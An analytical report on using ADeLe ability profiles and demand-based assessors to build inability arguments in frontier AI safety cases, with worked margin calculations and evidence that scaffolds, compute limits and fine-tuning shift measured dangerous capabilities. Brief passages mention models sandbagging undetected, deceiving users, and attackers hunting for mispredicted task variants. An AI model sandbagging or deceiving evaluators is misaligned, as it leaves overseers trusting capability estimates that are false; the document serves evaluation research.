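Zhou and colleagues applied the rubrics to 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. This required 289,944 ratings, too many for people to produce, so they used GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model.

To check GPT-4o's ratings, five people rated 50 items on each scale and then settled their differences through the Delphi method, a structured procedure for reaching a consensus. The agreement index equals 1 if raters agree perfectly and 0 if their ratings vary as much as random ones would. By convention, 0.7 counts as good. The five people averaged 0.83 before they conferred, and GPT-4o averaged 0.86 against their consensus. On a six-level scale, 0.86 corresponds to a typical gap of roughly one level between two raters. The ratings can therefore separate easy items from hard ones, but a single item's rating could easily be a level off.

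When GPT-4o and the human consensus differed by two levels or more, GPT-4o always gave the higher rating. If the people were right, some items rated as demanding are actually easy, and an AI model that passes them will appear more able than it is. A developer worried about missing a dangerous ability would prefer that error to underestimating the model.

GPT-4o's results were the most predictable of the 15 language models in the study, and they remained so when other models annotated the test in its place. The supplement includes this check because GPT-4o took the same test it had annotated, which might seem circular. With DeepSeek-V3 as annotator, agreement with people was 0.83 and predictions were about as accurate as before. A far smaller annotator, with 8 billion parameters, agreed less well with people (0.74) and gave somewhat worse predictions.

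Annotating a benchmark shows what it requires before any AI model takes it. Zhou and colleagues found that questions from a civil service examination, which supposedly measure logical reasoning, also made considerable demands on most of the other scales, so a test-taker could fail them for reasons unrelated to logic. TimeQA, a test of reasoning about time, had such uniformly low demands that it could hardly distinguish between capable models. A developer could use the same check on a rule-out test, where a model might fail because of an irrelevant demand and the developer might take that failure as evidence that the model lacks the dangerous capability.

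### From results to a profile

After a system takes the test, the researchers plot its success rate against the demand level on each scale. Hard items tend to be hard in several ways at once, so the researchers leave out items that are rated higher on another scale than on the one being plotted. For level 3 on natural science, they keep items rated 3 on that scale and no higher than 3 on any other. The same rule excludes a question rated 2 for quantitative reasoning and 5 for applied science from the quantitative reasoning plot, because failing it would be weak evidence about the system's math ability.

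They then fit a falling logistic curve to the success rates:

P(*l*) = 1/(1 + e^(k(*l* − c)))

Here k is the steepness of the curve and c is the level at which the system succeeds half the time. Strictly, ability is the area under the curve from level 0 upward. This is nearly equal to c for any system that passes almost everything at the lowest levels, and it can't go negative for weak systems. A system with an ability of 4 therefore passes only about half the items at level 4.

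For Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, 3,785 items met the condition for natural science. The model passed 62% of them, and its curve gave an ability of 4.3. If a test designer repeated the level 5 items 500 times, the model's overall score would fall below 40%, but its success rate at each level, and so its ability, would stay the same. Adding other AI models to the study would not change the ability either, which is the main advantage over the methods that need a population. However, according to the supplement, selecting items this way makes the curves depend on how the scales correlate in the battery, and calibration may suffer if few items are pure tests of one ability.

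The scale is weakest at the top, which matters because threshold judgments depend on the strongest models. Every item at level 5 or above falls into one group, and the strongest models still passed many of these. To bring the curve down, Zhou and colleagues add an artificial point, zero success at level 20, with as much weight as all the real data combined. Even so, small differences in pass rates can shift the estimates. If a model passes 80% of items at level 4 and 70% at level 5, a logistic curve through these two points crosses 50% at about level 6.6. If it passes 75% at level 5 instead, the curve crosses at about 8.8. The full fit would vary less because it uses more levels and the artificial point, but any ability estimate above 5 is an extrapolation.

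The 18 abilities together form the system's ability profile. Across the 15 models, which ranged from the early Babbage-002 to OpenAI's o1, abilities on the knowledge scales depended mostly on model size. Models that reason at length before answering were better at logical and quantitative problems, picking out relevant information, and modeling other minds, though the finding on modeling other minds rests on only about 300 items. In two model families, the largest model was little better than the second-largest on nearly every scale. A sample of 6,179 items, chosen to remove near-duplicates, gave almost the same profiles as the full battery, so an evaluator could build a profile for well under half the cost.

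### Comparing a profile with a task

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the use of a profile with a system whose four abilities are (1, 2, 4, 2) and an item whose demands on them are (0, 4, 1, 0). They predict failure because the item requires level 4 of the second ability and the system has only level 2. The comparison also suggests that raising the second ability or simplifying that part of the task might change the outcome, but that raising the third ability would not, since it already exceeds the demand.

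Turning such a comparison into a probability is harder. The supplement gives a formula that needs no training: pass each difference between ability and demand through the standard logistic function, then average the results. In the example, the differences are 1, −2, 3 and 2, which become probabilities of 73%, 12%, 95% and 88%. Their ordinary average is 67%, and their geometric mean, which gives more weight to low values, is 52%. Both are well above the 12% for the ability the system lacks, because averaging lets strengths make up for a weakness. That is realistic for some tasks but not others. Someone with poor eyesight can recognize a friend by voice, but a chemist's knowledge of law won't make up for a missing synthesis step.

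The best version of the formula lay between these two averages, and its predictions were only moderately good. For the best predictions, Zhou and colleagues train an assessor for each AI model. The assessor is a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees. It uses an item's 18 demand levels and its unguessability to predict the probability that the model will pass. The forest learns from data which shortfalls cause the model to fail.

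The random forest never uses the ability profile, so its accuracy does not validate the ability scores in that profile. Its accuracy is evidence that demand levels help predict success. A reader of a safety case would probably still find the profile more persuasive.

### How well the assessor predicts

The researchers compared this assessor with two others that work from the text of the question. One is a random forest that uses word embeddings, and the other is a language model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned to predict success. They trained each kind of assessor separately for each of the 15 AI models.

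They scored the predictions using AUROC and expected calibration error. AUROC measures discrimination, which is the chance that the assessor assigned a higher probability to an item the AI model passed than to one it failed. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Expected calibration error measures the gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, so lower is better. To calculate it, the researchers group items by predicted probability, find the gap between each group's average prediction and its actual success rate, and average those gaps.

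The table gives the preprint's averages, which count the more accurate AI models more heavily. Each cell shows AUROC and then calibration error.

| Items to predict | Demand levels | Word embeddings | Fine-tuned language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New items from familiar tasks | 0.839 / 0.011 | 0.805 / 0.032 | 0.840 / 0.043 |
| Items from new tasks | 0.810 / 0.022 | 0.740 / 0.047 | 0.788 / 0.075 |
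| Items from new benchmarks | 0.747 / 0.037 | 0.480 / 0.114 | 0.692 / 0.121 |

On familiar tasks, the demand-based assessor discriminates no better than the fine-tuned model. Once the items have ratings, though, training it took four seconds on a laptop chip, compared with 300 hours on a data center GPU for the fine-tuned model. On new tasks, it discriminates only slightly better (0.810 against 0.788), but its calibration error is less than a third as large (0.022 against 0.075). On new benchmarks, it ranks a success above a failure about three times in four, while the assessor using embeddings does slightly worse than guessing.

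For o1, the best model in the study, the advantage of demand levels in discrimination was smaller than average. On new benchmarks, discrimination was nearly the same with demand levels (0.710) as with the fine-tuned model (0.704), although calibration was still much better with demand levels (0.015 against 0.095). For GPT-4o, which does not reason at length before answering, demand levels were also clearly better at discrimination (0.826 against 0.740).

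Zhou and colleagues give two reasons why predictions are less accurate on unfamiliar material. The 20 benchmarks cover different regions of the space of demands, so removing one can leave a region with no training data. There are also too few very hard items to challenge the strongest models. Zhou and colleagues expect that a battery with denser coverage would make predictions as accurate for new tasks as for familiar ones. This is plausible but untested, and such a battery would be hardest to build for hazardous tasks, where items are scarce and expensive.

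An assessor can easily be well calibrated without being useful. The o1 model passed 84% of the battery, so an assessor that predicted 84% for every item would be perfectly calibrated, but it couldn't identify which items o1 would fail. Calibration is valuable only alongside discrimination, the ability to distinguish items the model will pass from items it will fail. Good calibration is more impressive on new benchmarks, where a fixed guess would usually be wrong.

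An average also says most about the predictions an assessor makes most often. For o1, more than half of the 16,108 predictions were above 90%. Only two were below 10%. An inability argument needs exactly that kind of confident prediction of failure, and for the strongest model in the study there is almost no evidence about whether it would be right. There is more evidence for slightly weaker models. The assessors for o1-mini and GPT-4o each made several hundred predictions below 10%, and overall their probabilities closely matched the observed success rates, though only on familiar tasks. (Certifying very small probabilities of success is harder still.)

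### How much the eighteen scales add

The supplement reports tests with much simpler inputs. In one, the researchers asked GPT-4o to rate each question's difficulty from 1 to 5, with no rubric, and trained a random forest on that rating alone. In others, they used only some of their own scales, or combined the difficulty rating with Bloom's taxonomy, a classification of learning goals that teachers use. The table shows the AUROC for each test, along with the *Nature* version's figures for the full set of scales.

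| Inputs to the random forest | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 scales and unguessability | 0.838 | 0.811 | 0.747 |
| The six most informative of these | 0.811 | 0.784 | 0.742 |
| All except atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.827 | 0.798 | 0.731 |
| Atypicality, volume and unguessability only | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.644 |
| Bloom's taxonomy and one difficulty rating | 0.765 | 0.748 | 0.706 |
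| One difficulty rating | 0.729 | 0.704 | 0.699 |

The full set performs best in every comparison. Its lead over a single difficulty rating is about 0.11 on both familiar and new tasks, but only 0.05 on new benchmarks, where the single rating also does slightly better than the fine-tuned language model. So most of the discrimination that remains on new benchmarks comes from a general sense of how hard a question is. This fits the earlier finding that a single factor accounts for much of the variation in AI test scores.

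The full set was again better calibrated on new benchmarks, which are the more important test. The single rating had almost no calibration error on familiar tasks, because a forest with only five possible inputs learns the success rate for each. On new benchmarks its error rose to 0.090, more than twice that of the full set.

Some of the 18 scales may be unnecessary. On new benchmarks, the six most informative discriminated almost as well as the full set, but their calibration error was higher (0.056 versus 0.038). When the researchers added scales one at a time, starting with the most informative, prediction on unfamiliar material stopped improving after about eight. They defend the full set by arguing that different scales matter for different AI models. Logical reasoning, for instance, was the second most informative input for Meta's Llama models but was not in the top ten for a family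 of smaller reasoning models from DeepSeek. A short list chosen for today's models and benchmarks might therefore work badly for the next ones. This defense is reasonable, but it doesn't establish how many separate abilities the data can distinguish.

Guessing, familiarity and length alone predict success with an AUROC of 0.742, so much of a model's success on these benchmarks follows from how the questions are built. Developers who read ability directly from a benchmark score are partly measuring these features.

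### What version 1.0 leaves out

All the items are text questions with answers that software can grade. None of the 18 scales measures planning, using tools, or recovering from a mistake partway through a long job, and the battery has few items that require interaction. An evaluator who wanted a profile of an AI agent's ability to break into a network would need new scales and new tasks. Zhou and colleagues say users can extend the rubrics, and they name image-handling systems and agents as later targets.

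Some of the existing scales also need more data. Hardly any items in the sampled benchmarks place high demands on modeling other minds or on spatial reasoning. Among items where spatial reasoning was the dominant demand, success did not even fall as the demand level rose. A system's score on the spatial reasoning scale means little until there are harder items that mainly test that ability.

Several scales are strongly correlated. The scale for forming concepts and abstractions correlates above 0.8 with two other scales, in a group that includes logical reasoning and the scales for monitoring one's own thinking. The researchers respond that items can still be high on one scale and low on the other at this level of correlation, and that different benchmarks would produce different correlations. This is true, but an analyst who has few such items can't tell which of two abilities a system lacks.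 In the four-ability example, the analyst would know that the system will probably fail, but not what would have to improve for it to succeed.

The scales also rest on human concepts, which makes a profile readable but assumes that tasks are hard for AI systems for reasons people would recognize. This assumption sometimes fails. For example, two phrasings of a question can get identical ratings on every scale even though a model answers only one correctly. The supplement lists this sensitivity to wording among the sources of error that the method can't remove.

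For dangerous capabilities, the most serious gap is that the rubrics stop at level 5+. If only 300 people alive could do a task, as might be true of the specialist work in Anthropic's upper biology threshold, the task would be near level 8 under the rule behind the rubrics. Zhou and colleagues propose keeping the present rubrics and adding a second set, running from 5 to 10+, for items that reach the top of the first, which would keep old and new scores comparable. The new rubrics may be harder to check than to write, because annotators would have to distinguish between tasks that very few people can do.

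A secondary author of the paper, in the post *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, is most interested in a different extension, from abilities to propensities (what a system tends to do when it has the ability). The post suggests that this could help with evaluations of alignment and control. The method would first need some changes, because an ability curve relies on success falling as a task demands more, and it is less obvious what should replace the demand level when evaluating whether a model will deceive its users.

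## How could a profile or a prediction strengthen a safety case?

ADeLe compares a system's abilities with a task's demands, mainly to find work that the system can do reliably. A developer making an inability argument would use the same comparison to look for abilities that fall short of the demands. The usual evidence for such an argument is a failed test, which shows only that the model did not do a particular task under particular conditions. A measured shortfall could also indicate why the model failed, by how much, and which other tasks it should fail for the same reason.

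### The argument and its premises

The argument for using profiles in this way has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Causing the harm requires certain tasks, and people can describe in advance how much of each ability those tasks demand.
2. Evaluators can estimate an AI model's abilities on the same scales as the demands.
3. The model's chance of success on a task depends on how far its abilities meet the demands.
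4. Therefore, if the model falls well short of a demand that an attacker can't avoid, the shortfall is evidence that the model can't do the harmful thing.

The evidence that people can describe a task's demands comes mostly from short text questions, on which ADeLe's annotators agreed fairly well. Real work is harder to rate. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) matched the profiles of six AI systems to the work of 410 employees. Rating the employees' tasks with the same rubrics as the test items would have been the most direct method, but Prunty and colleagues judged this rarely feasible, because employees would have to rate every instance of their work and most jobs have no dataset of tasks for software to rate. Prunty and colleagues instead asked employees how important each ability was for an activity.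 The answers help an employer decide where to try AI first, but they can't show whether a system meets a demand, which a safety case needs to show. Hazardous work would be even harder to rate, because few people know how to do it and detailed descriptions of it would be dangerous.

A profile also has to include the abilities that matter. A secondary author of the ADeLe paper acknowledged in a 2025 post that the method assumes a universal set of abilities, with no alien ones that only superhuman systems would have. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) are less confident of this in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. They suggest, for example, that a language model also trained on genomic data might spot biological threats that people miss. A rubric built from human psychology could easily lack a scale for that ability.

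Evaluators can already estimate many general abilities from text questions. Zhou and colleagues object that safety researchers talk about "capability" levels they have never defined or scaled, and ADeLe does define its levels. The support is partial for hazardous subjects. Spagliardi and colleagues found that item response theory sensibly described how models responded to safety benchmarks, including one about biological weapons. However, they cannot place a real task on their scale if no model has tried it.

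The link between success and demands has the best support of the three premises. *Beyond the high score* (2025), which applies ability profiles to groups of AI agents, gives the usual model, in which the chance of success is a function, such as a logistic curve, of ability minus demand. On most of ADeLe's scales, models' success rates do fall as demands rise, but they fall gradually. A language model passes about half the items at its ability level and may pass many that are a level higher. Prunty and colleagues compare an AI system to a high jumper who clears any bar up to two meters and reliably fails above it, but they call the analogy simplistic.

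As with any rule-out test, a shortfall shows inability only if the task can't be done without meeting the demand and the tests brought out the model's best performance. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that any evaluation can establish that the tests did so. Their objection also applies to an ability estimate, since it comes from the same kind of test result. The estimate can support a conditional claim that, with the tools and elicitation used, the model falls short of the demand by a given amount.

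That is much weaker than some proposed wording for safety cases. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of a system that can't cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used", which no ability profile could establish. The paper also treats trained refusals as an intrinsic limit on a model, but further training can remove them, so they are poor evidence for a claim that is supposed to hold even after the model is modified.

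A "dangerous capability profile" may likewise include more than abilities. The profile in *FUSE* (2026), a framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities, has an entry for each stage of a path to misuse. The last entry records how often the model fails to comply with harmful requests and how severe its answers are when it does comply. Keeping these two numbers separate is sensible, because otherwise a model that almost never complies could look the same as one that almost always does. But a high refusal rate doesn't mean the model lacks ability, and a developer can't subtract a task's demands from it.

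### Where the methods fit in a cyber safety case

In 2024, researchers from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Safety Institute published a detailed outline of an inability argument. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, start from the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk if its developer releases it. They connect this claim to test results in four steps:

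- A risk model names an attacker, a method and a target. In their main example, the AI system helps someone with some technical background but no expertise to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could.
- A proxy task stands in for the real attack. They use two sets of capture-the-flag challenges, in which the test-taker has to find a string of text hidden in a computer system. One set tests finding flaws and the other tests exploiting them.
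- An evaluation setting specifies how the model takes the test. It might work alone as an agent, work with occasional human hints, or assist a person in an uplift trial.
- The result has to fall below a score that represents the apprentice's level, with evidence that the evaluators made no serious errors and elicited the model's abilities properly.

The example is out of date for the strongest models, since OpenAI found in September 2026 that Astra had reached a far higher cyber threshold. The example's structure still applies to weaker models and to other inability arguments, and it shows where a better measurement would help.

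None of the methods can help much with the risk models. Goemans and colleagues recommend testing the easiest harmful scenarios, reasoning that an AI model that can't help with those probably can't help with harder ones. Evaluators could use demand ratings to check which scenarios are easiest, but only among those someone has thought of. For new kinds of attack, the template relies on monitoring after release.

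Goemans and colleagues would use expert opinion and experiments to support the claim that a proxy task is like the real one. A developer could add demand profiles of both tasks. For a rule-out test, the proxy should demand no more than the real task on any scale, so that any model able to do the real task could also do the proxy. Suppose the real task demands level 4 in logical reasoning, level 3 in knowledge of computing, and level 4 in identifying relevant information. A proxy with demands of (4, 3, 2) passes this check, but one with demands of (2, 5, 2) does not, even though its average is lower than the real task's. A model might fail the second proxy because it lacks obscure computing knowledge that an attacker wouldn't need.

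Some evidence shows that profiling finds such mismatches. The ADeLe Team (2026) compared the abilities that 14 ordinary benchmarks are claimed to measure with those their items demand. For each benchmark, they divided the number of dimensions both claimed and measured by the number that were claimed, measured or both. The best result was 40%, for SciBench, a set of university science problems, and nine of the 14 scored zero. This standard is harsh because every extra ability a benchmark measures lowers its score, but extra demands are a serious flaw in a rule-out test. Goemans and colleagues themselves note that developers under commercial pressure have an incentive to choose tasks their model does badly on, and published profiles would help with this problem too.

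The check depends on an accurate profile of the real task. The scales would also have to cover planning and tool use, which version 1.0 of ADeLe does not. Two tasks could match on every available scale and still differ in what makes the real task hard.

*How far below the threshold is the model?* The template needs a score that separates the non-expert from the apprentice, and the best way to find one is to give both groups the test. An ability scale might make the threshold meaningful beyond that one test. Prunty and colleagues suggest that people could take selected items from an annotated battery, which would put human and AI profiles on the same scales. They say researchers could, in principle, also profile a person working with an AI system. That would be closer to the risk model, which concerns what the non-expert and the model can do together.

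If the threshold and the result were on the same scale, a developer could report the margin between them and its uncertainty. Goemans and colleagues recommend conservative thresholds, so that an attacker who gets somewhat more out of a model than the evaluators did still can't do anything dangerous. An ability scale would at least provide a unit for measuring how conservative a threshold is, which is hard to judge on a test that reports only a percentage.

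Evaluators can run only some of the challenges an attacker might face, so a safety case also has to address whether the result would hold for untested variants. Goemans and colleagues mention "prediction evals", which measure how accurately someone can forecast results under untested conditions, as possible evidence that a proxy is representative. To make such forecasts, an evaluator could train an assessor on one group of challenges, record its predictions for a second group, and then run a random sample of the second group to check them. If the predictions were accurate, the developer would have a reason to extend the result to similar challenges.

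The assessor needs to learn from a mix of successes and failures. If the model fails every challenge in the training group, the assessor will predict failure everywhere, even where that is wrong. A developer would have to include easier challenges, or train the assessor on harmless tasks with similar demands and accept that its predictions are less reliable on unfamiliar material.

The template supports a decision about one model, but a developer that tracked the relevant abilities across releases could also estimate how long the argument will hold. If an ability has risen by about 0.3 levels with each release, a shortfall of 1.5 levels would last roughly five more releases at that rate. Goemans and colleagues also suggest tracking how performance changes with scale within a model family, as evidence against a sudden jump in ability that might let a model sandbag undetected.

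Barnett and Thiergart explain how such warnings can fail. Developers often look for a precursor, an easier skill that they expect to appear before the dangerous one. But the dangerous skill may appear before the next scheduled test, or the same improvement in training may produce both skills at once. Tracking a trend in an underlying ability avoids having to guess which skill will come first. This approach still depends on progress staying fairly smooth, and one new training method could raise several abilities together.

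Measuring one step better adds only limited confidence to the whole safety case if the other steps remain uncertain. Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as simply true or false, but suggest that later versions could assign probabilities to claims and combine them across the argument. If a developer is 90% confident in each of the four steps, and errors in them are independent, its confidence in the whole argument is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Raising confidence in the result step alone to 99% increases the total to only 72%. Goemans and colleagues chose a qualitative threshold for overall risk because they thought a numerical one would suggest more rigor than the field has. The same concern applies to these probabilities, most of which would be expert guesses.

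### A worked example of a margin

In an example with invented figures, an AI model has to draw up a timetable for a large school from hundreds of conflicting requests. Two annotators rate the task's demand for logical reasoning at 4 and 5, so the average is 4.5. The model's measured ability in logical reasoning is 3.8, with a standard error of 0.3.

margin = ability − demand = 3.8 − 4.5 = −0.7

The shortfall is 2.3 times the standard error. If the errors are normally distributed, there is about a 1% chance that the model's true ability is 4.5 or higher. This may not be enough for a developer to report 99% confidence that the model can't do the task.

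That would be a mistake, because a model whose ability is below the demand will still sometimes succeed. How often depends on the steepness of the curve, k:

P(success) = 1/(1 + e^(−k × margin))

The chance of success is about 20% with k = 2, compared with 33% with k = 1 and 11% with k = 3. It also depends on the model's ability, which is uncertain, with a 95% range from about 3.2 to 4.4. With k = 2, the chance of success is 7% at the low end of that range and 45% at the high end. So even if the developer is almost certain that the model falls short, it should still expect the model to produce a good timetable about one time in five.

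A 1% chance of success would require a shortfall of 2.3 levels with k = 2, or 4.6 levels with k = 1, which is nearly the whole length of ADeLe's present scale. A developer should therefore base the margin it requires on the chance of success it can accept, rather than on a number of standard errors.

Now suppose the timetable also demands level 4 in identifying relevant information, and the model's ability there is only 3.0. With k = 2, this second shortfall would by itself reduce the chance of success to 12%. The combined effect depends on whether one ability can make up for the other. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) describes two kinds of model for combining abilities. In a compensatory model, the analyst adds the abilities before the formula turns them into a probability. In a noncompensatory model, the analyst multiplies the separate probabilities that each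 ability is sufficient. The table shows both applied to the timetable, along with a case in which the second ability is 5.0, above the demand.

| Second ability | Margin on second ability | Chance of success if the task needs both (multiplying) | Chance of success if one can make up for the other (adding margins) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | −1.0 | 2% | 3% |
| 5.0 | +1.0 | 17% | 65% |

A second weakness strengthens the inability argument by reducing the chance of success from 20% to 2% or 3%. If the second ability is strong, the conclusion depends on the model used to combine the two abilities. Adding their margins assumes that one level of one ability is equivalent to one level of the other, which the rubrics do not establish.

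*Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) notes that the right way to combine abilities depends on the task. Someone has to study the task and defend the choice, so the profile doesn't remove expert judgment from the safety case. The paper does offer a partial check: if the ability estimates stay very uncertain, the analyst either has too few test items or has left out an important ability or bias. A developer should also ask who will be using the model. If a person sorts the requests by hand before passing them on, the second weakness hardly matters and the chance of success goes back to about 20%. (Tools can remove a weakness in the same way.)

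The task rating is the weakest part of the calculation, because a single rating is commonly off by one level, which is more than three times the standard error of the ability estimate. If the annotators rated the task one level too high and the true demand for logical reasoning is 3.5, the margin becomes +0.3 and the chance of success on that demand alone rises from 20% to 65%. If they rated it one level too low, the chance falls to 3%.

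A safety case should therefore include the uncertainty in both the model's ability and the task's demand. If the demand has a standard error of 0.5, the combined error is √(0.3² + 0.5²), or 0.58, and the shortfall is 1.2 times that error. The chance that the model's ability meets the demand is then more than 11%, compared with 1% when the developer treated the demand rating as exact.

It also matters whether the annotator overrates or underrates demands. GPT-4o's largest disagreements with people in ADeLe were all overratings. Overrating test items is the cautious mistake because it can make the model look more capable than it is, but overrating the dangerous task makes the model's shortfall look too large. The two errors would cancel if the annotator overrated everything equally, but a developer can't assume this when the dangerous task is unlike anything in the test battery. Adding more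 annotators reduces random error but not any bias they share.

### What proponents claim

The secondary author's 2025 post makes the most direct argument for using ADeLe in AI safety. It presents the method as a complement to red-teaming and domain-specific tests. An evaluator might run well-designed cybersecurity tasks and also build a general profile of the model. The profile would give red-teamers a baseline, and the domain tests would show what the model does on the tasks that matter most.

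In the post's best example, a high score on a new cyber benchmark might reflect knowledge of security or an ability to plan and carry out an attack. These have very different implications for a threshold, and a single score can't distinguish them. Similarly, a model might do well on a test of deception because it understands other minds or because it is skilled at software engineering. The author hopes that separating such abilities will help researchers identify the levels that call for more caution, instead of relying on a model's size or overall benchmark score.

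The post accepts that good domain tests can provide much of the evidence needed in a narrow field such as hacking. But it argues that they can replace a profile only if they cover every relevant level of difficulty and closely mirror the tasks people care about in practice, which is hard to verify without an analysis much like ADeLe's. It also argues that the extra work is small, because an annotator has to judge how hard an item is but doesn't have to solve it.

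This is a reasonable case for adding profiles to existing evaluations. The claim about cost is convincing for benchmark questions, which already exist in large numbers, but less convincing for hazardous tasks, because experts would have to write and check both the items and the ratings. The author admits to a likely bias and reasons from ADeLe's results on ordinary benchmarks. A stronger argument would need a trial in which a profile changed or corrected a judgment about a dangerous capability.

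The ADeLe Team makes the broader claim that its method could become a standard framework for policymaking and security auditing. It also compares the method with AI capability scales from the OECD, an intergovernmental organization. Experts assign AI systems levels on the OECD scales without deriving them from experiments. ADeLe's levels come from test results, so other researchers can check whether they predict anything. This is an advantage for a safety case, because outsiders should be able to challenge it.

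Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) goes too far when it says the profile can predict performance "on any tasks", given how much accuracy fell on unfamiliar benchmarks and that unfamiliar tasks are the important ones for a dangerous-capability judgment.

### Safe operating areas and dangerous thresholds

Research on predictable AI began with a different safety problem, finding the work that an unreliable system can safely do. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) calls the conditions in which a system is predictably good enough its "validity envelope". For a self-driving car that has trouble only on winding roads, the envelope would be straight roads. Formally, it is the largest set of cases in which expected performance is at least a chosen level ω and prediction error is at most a chosen amount σ. Zhou and colleagues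 use the term "safety operating areas" for a similar idea.

An assessor can mark out such an area by rejecting tasks that the system will probably fail. Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) measured how large the area would be for 41 language models in *PredictaBoard*. They paired each model with 12 simple assessors and calculated the share of questions that an assessor could accept while keeping the model's error rate below a chosen limit. For the best pairs, the share was fairly large at a limit of 20% but much smaller at 10%. At limits stricter than 5%, it was close to zero for every assessor. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that very low limits are crucial when AI systems pose catastrophic risks.

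Their assessors used word patterns and embeddings, and most predicted little better than chance, so assessors that used demand levels would probably do better. But a larger operating area wouldn't settle a threshold judgment, because errors matter differently there than in ordinary use. If an employer gives a model 1,000 jobs, and a well-calibrated assessor predicts a 99% chance of success on each, about ten will go wrong. The employer can check the work, absorb the cost and still benefit overall, because the average result is what matters.

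Now suppose a developer has 1,000 variants of a harmful task, and the assessor predicts a 1% chance of success on each. The predictions are just as confident and well calibrated, but about ten attempts will succeed, and one success may be enough to cause the harm. Calibration tests also usually assume that variants are chosen at random, whereas an attacker will look for the ones the assessor got wrong and can often try again after a failure.

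The employer can shrink the operating area whenever predictions are doubtful, giving the remaining work to people. A developer making an inability argument has no such option. It has to account for every route to the harm that an attacker could use, including the ones for which its predictions are poor. (Rare successes raise further statistical problems.)

Operating areas are more useful in a safety case that relies on safeguards. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses ADeLe's demand levels as inputs to assessors that predict risk before a model responds to a prompt. A developer could block requests with a high predicted risk or send them to a human reviewer. This use doesn't require proof that the model is incapable of anything, and the developer can set a strict cutoff because a false alarm would only delay or block a request.

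## Do the estimates hold when tools, elicitation or the model's effort change?

In the school timetable example, the ability estimate of 3.8 and the resulting shortfall applied to the model with the prompt, tools, computation limit and scaffold that the evaluator had chosen. But a capability threshold concerns the most that an attacker could get out of the model. An attacker with ordinary access can write a better scaffold, spend more on computation, or wait until somebody publishes a better method. One who has stolen the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) can also retrain it.

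Adding test items does not answer this objection, because it only shrinks the standard error around the model's ability as tested. An evaluator could report 3.80 ± 0.05 for a model that reaches 4.6 with more skillful elicitation. A safety case based on that estimate would be wrong even though the error bar was correct for the configuration tested. A modest safety margin could cover the difference if configurations mattered little, but some measured effects are as large as the gap between successive model generations.

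### How much the configuration matters

In one of Anthropic's tests of AI research ability, a model has to speed up a kernel, a small program that runs on an AI chip. Anthropic equates a 4-fold speedup with one hour of human work, a 200-fold speedup with eight hours, and a 300-fold speedup with 40 hours. The table shows each model's best result.

| Model | Scaffold | Best speedup | Highest mark passed |
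|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Standard | 252× | 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 190× | 1 hour |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Experimental | 427× | 40 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Standard | 399× | 40 hours |

With the standard scaffold, Opus 4.6 did worse than its predecessor and missed the 8-hour mark. With the experimental scaffold, it passed the 40-hour mark and slightly beat the standard-scaffold result of Mythos Preview, a much stronger model. These are best results, not averages, so luck may explain part of the gaps. Anthropic did not base its threshold determination on them, because its models had already saturated the suite. But an evaluator who used the 8-hour mark as a rule-out test would have reached opposite conclusions about Opus 4.6 depending on the scaffold.

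Limits on computation can also lower a model's scores. When outside testers had Mythos Preview attack simulated computer networks, its performance was still rising when it reached their token limit (a cap on how much text a model can process). Anthropic describes those results as a lower bound, and says the same of outside tests of AI research in which the model ran short of time. Anthropic also found a bug in its own tests that had limited some models to a fifth of the text they could take in at once. It reran the tests for Opus 4.6, and the new scores did not change its earlier determinations.

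A change that should make a task harder can instead improve a model's results. Anthropic tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 could exploit bugs in the Firefox browser, and the model did better after the crashes caused by the two most exploitable bugs were removed. After reading a few transcripts, Anthropic's testers guessed that the model had recognized the two bugs as promising but could not turn them into working attacks, and that without them it explored the others more thoroughly. This result conflicts with the assumption behind ability curves that success falls as a task gets harder.

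Fine-tuning can completely invalidate a model's test results. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), which studies what reinforcement learning adds to a language model's reasoning, treats a task as practically impossible for a model that fails it in all 128 attempts. The paper limits this claim to performance "under the current model parameters", which fine-tuning changes.

Staff impressions also depend on the configuration. Anthropic asked 18 employees about Mythos Preview. One thought it could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer, and four gave it even odds of doing so after three more months of scaffold work. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall after discussion. It also doubted that better elicitation would generally fix the weaknesses it had documented, such as stating errors with confidence. That doubt may have been right, but Anthropic could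 not test it on scaffolds that did not yet exist.

A model's score can drop because it can no longer solve some tasks or only because it solves them less reliably. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) illustrates the difference with an invented example. A model solves nine of ten tasks on every attempt. After one change to its surroundings, it solves six on every attempt and never solves the other four. After a different change, it still solves all nine, but only on some attempts. Both changes could lower its average score to 60%, but an attacker who can retry could still get nine tasks solved after the second change and only six after the first. When the researchers ran 13 real models in one altered set-up, every model completely lost the ability to solve some tasks.

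### What it is for a model to have a capability

Opus 4.6 reached a 427-fold speedup with an experimental scaffold. Whether it had that ability before anyone wrote the scaffold depends partly on what "ability" means, but the answer determines what an evaluator should test.

Harding and Sharadin (2024) argue in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* that a model has a capability if, under some conditions, it reliably succeeds when it "tries". Trying here means only that the best explanation of the output is that it was directed at the task. Suppose a user tells a model to answer 57 to everything and then asks for 23 + 34. The answer is correct, but the model was not adding. An evaluator can check for this by changing 23 to 24 and by rewording the question. If the model is adding, only the first change should alter its answer.

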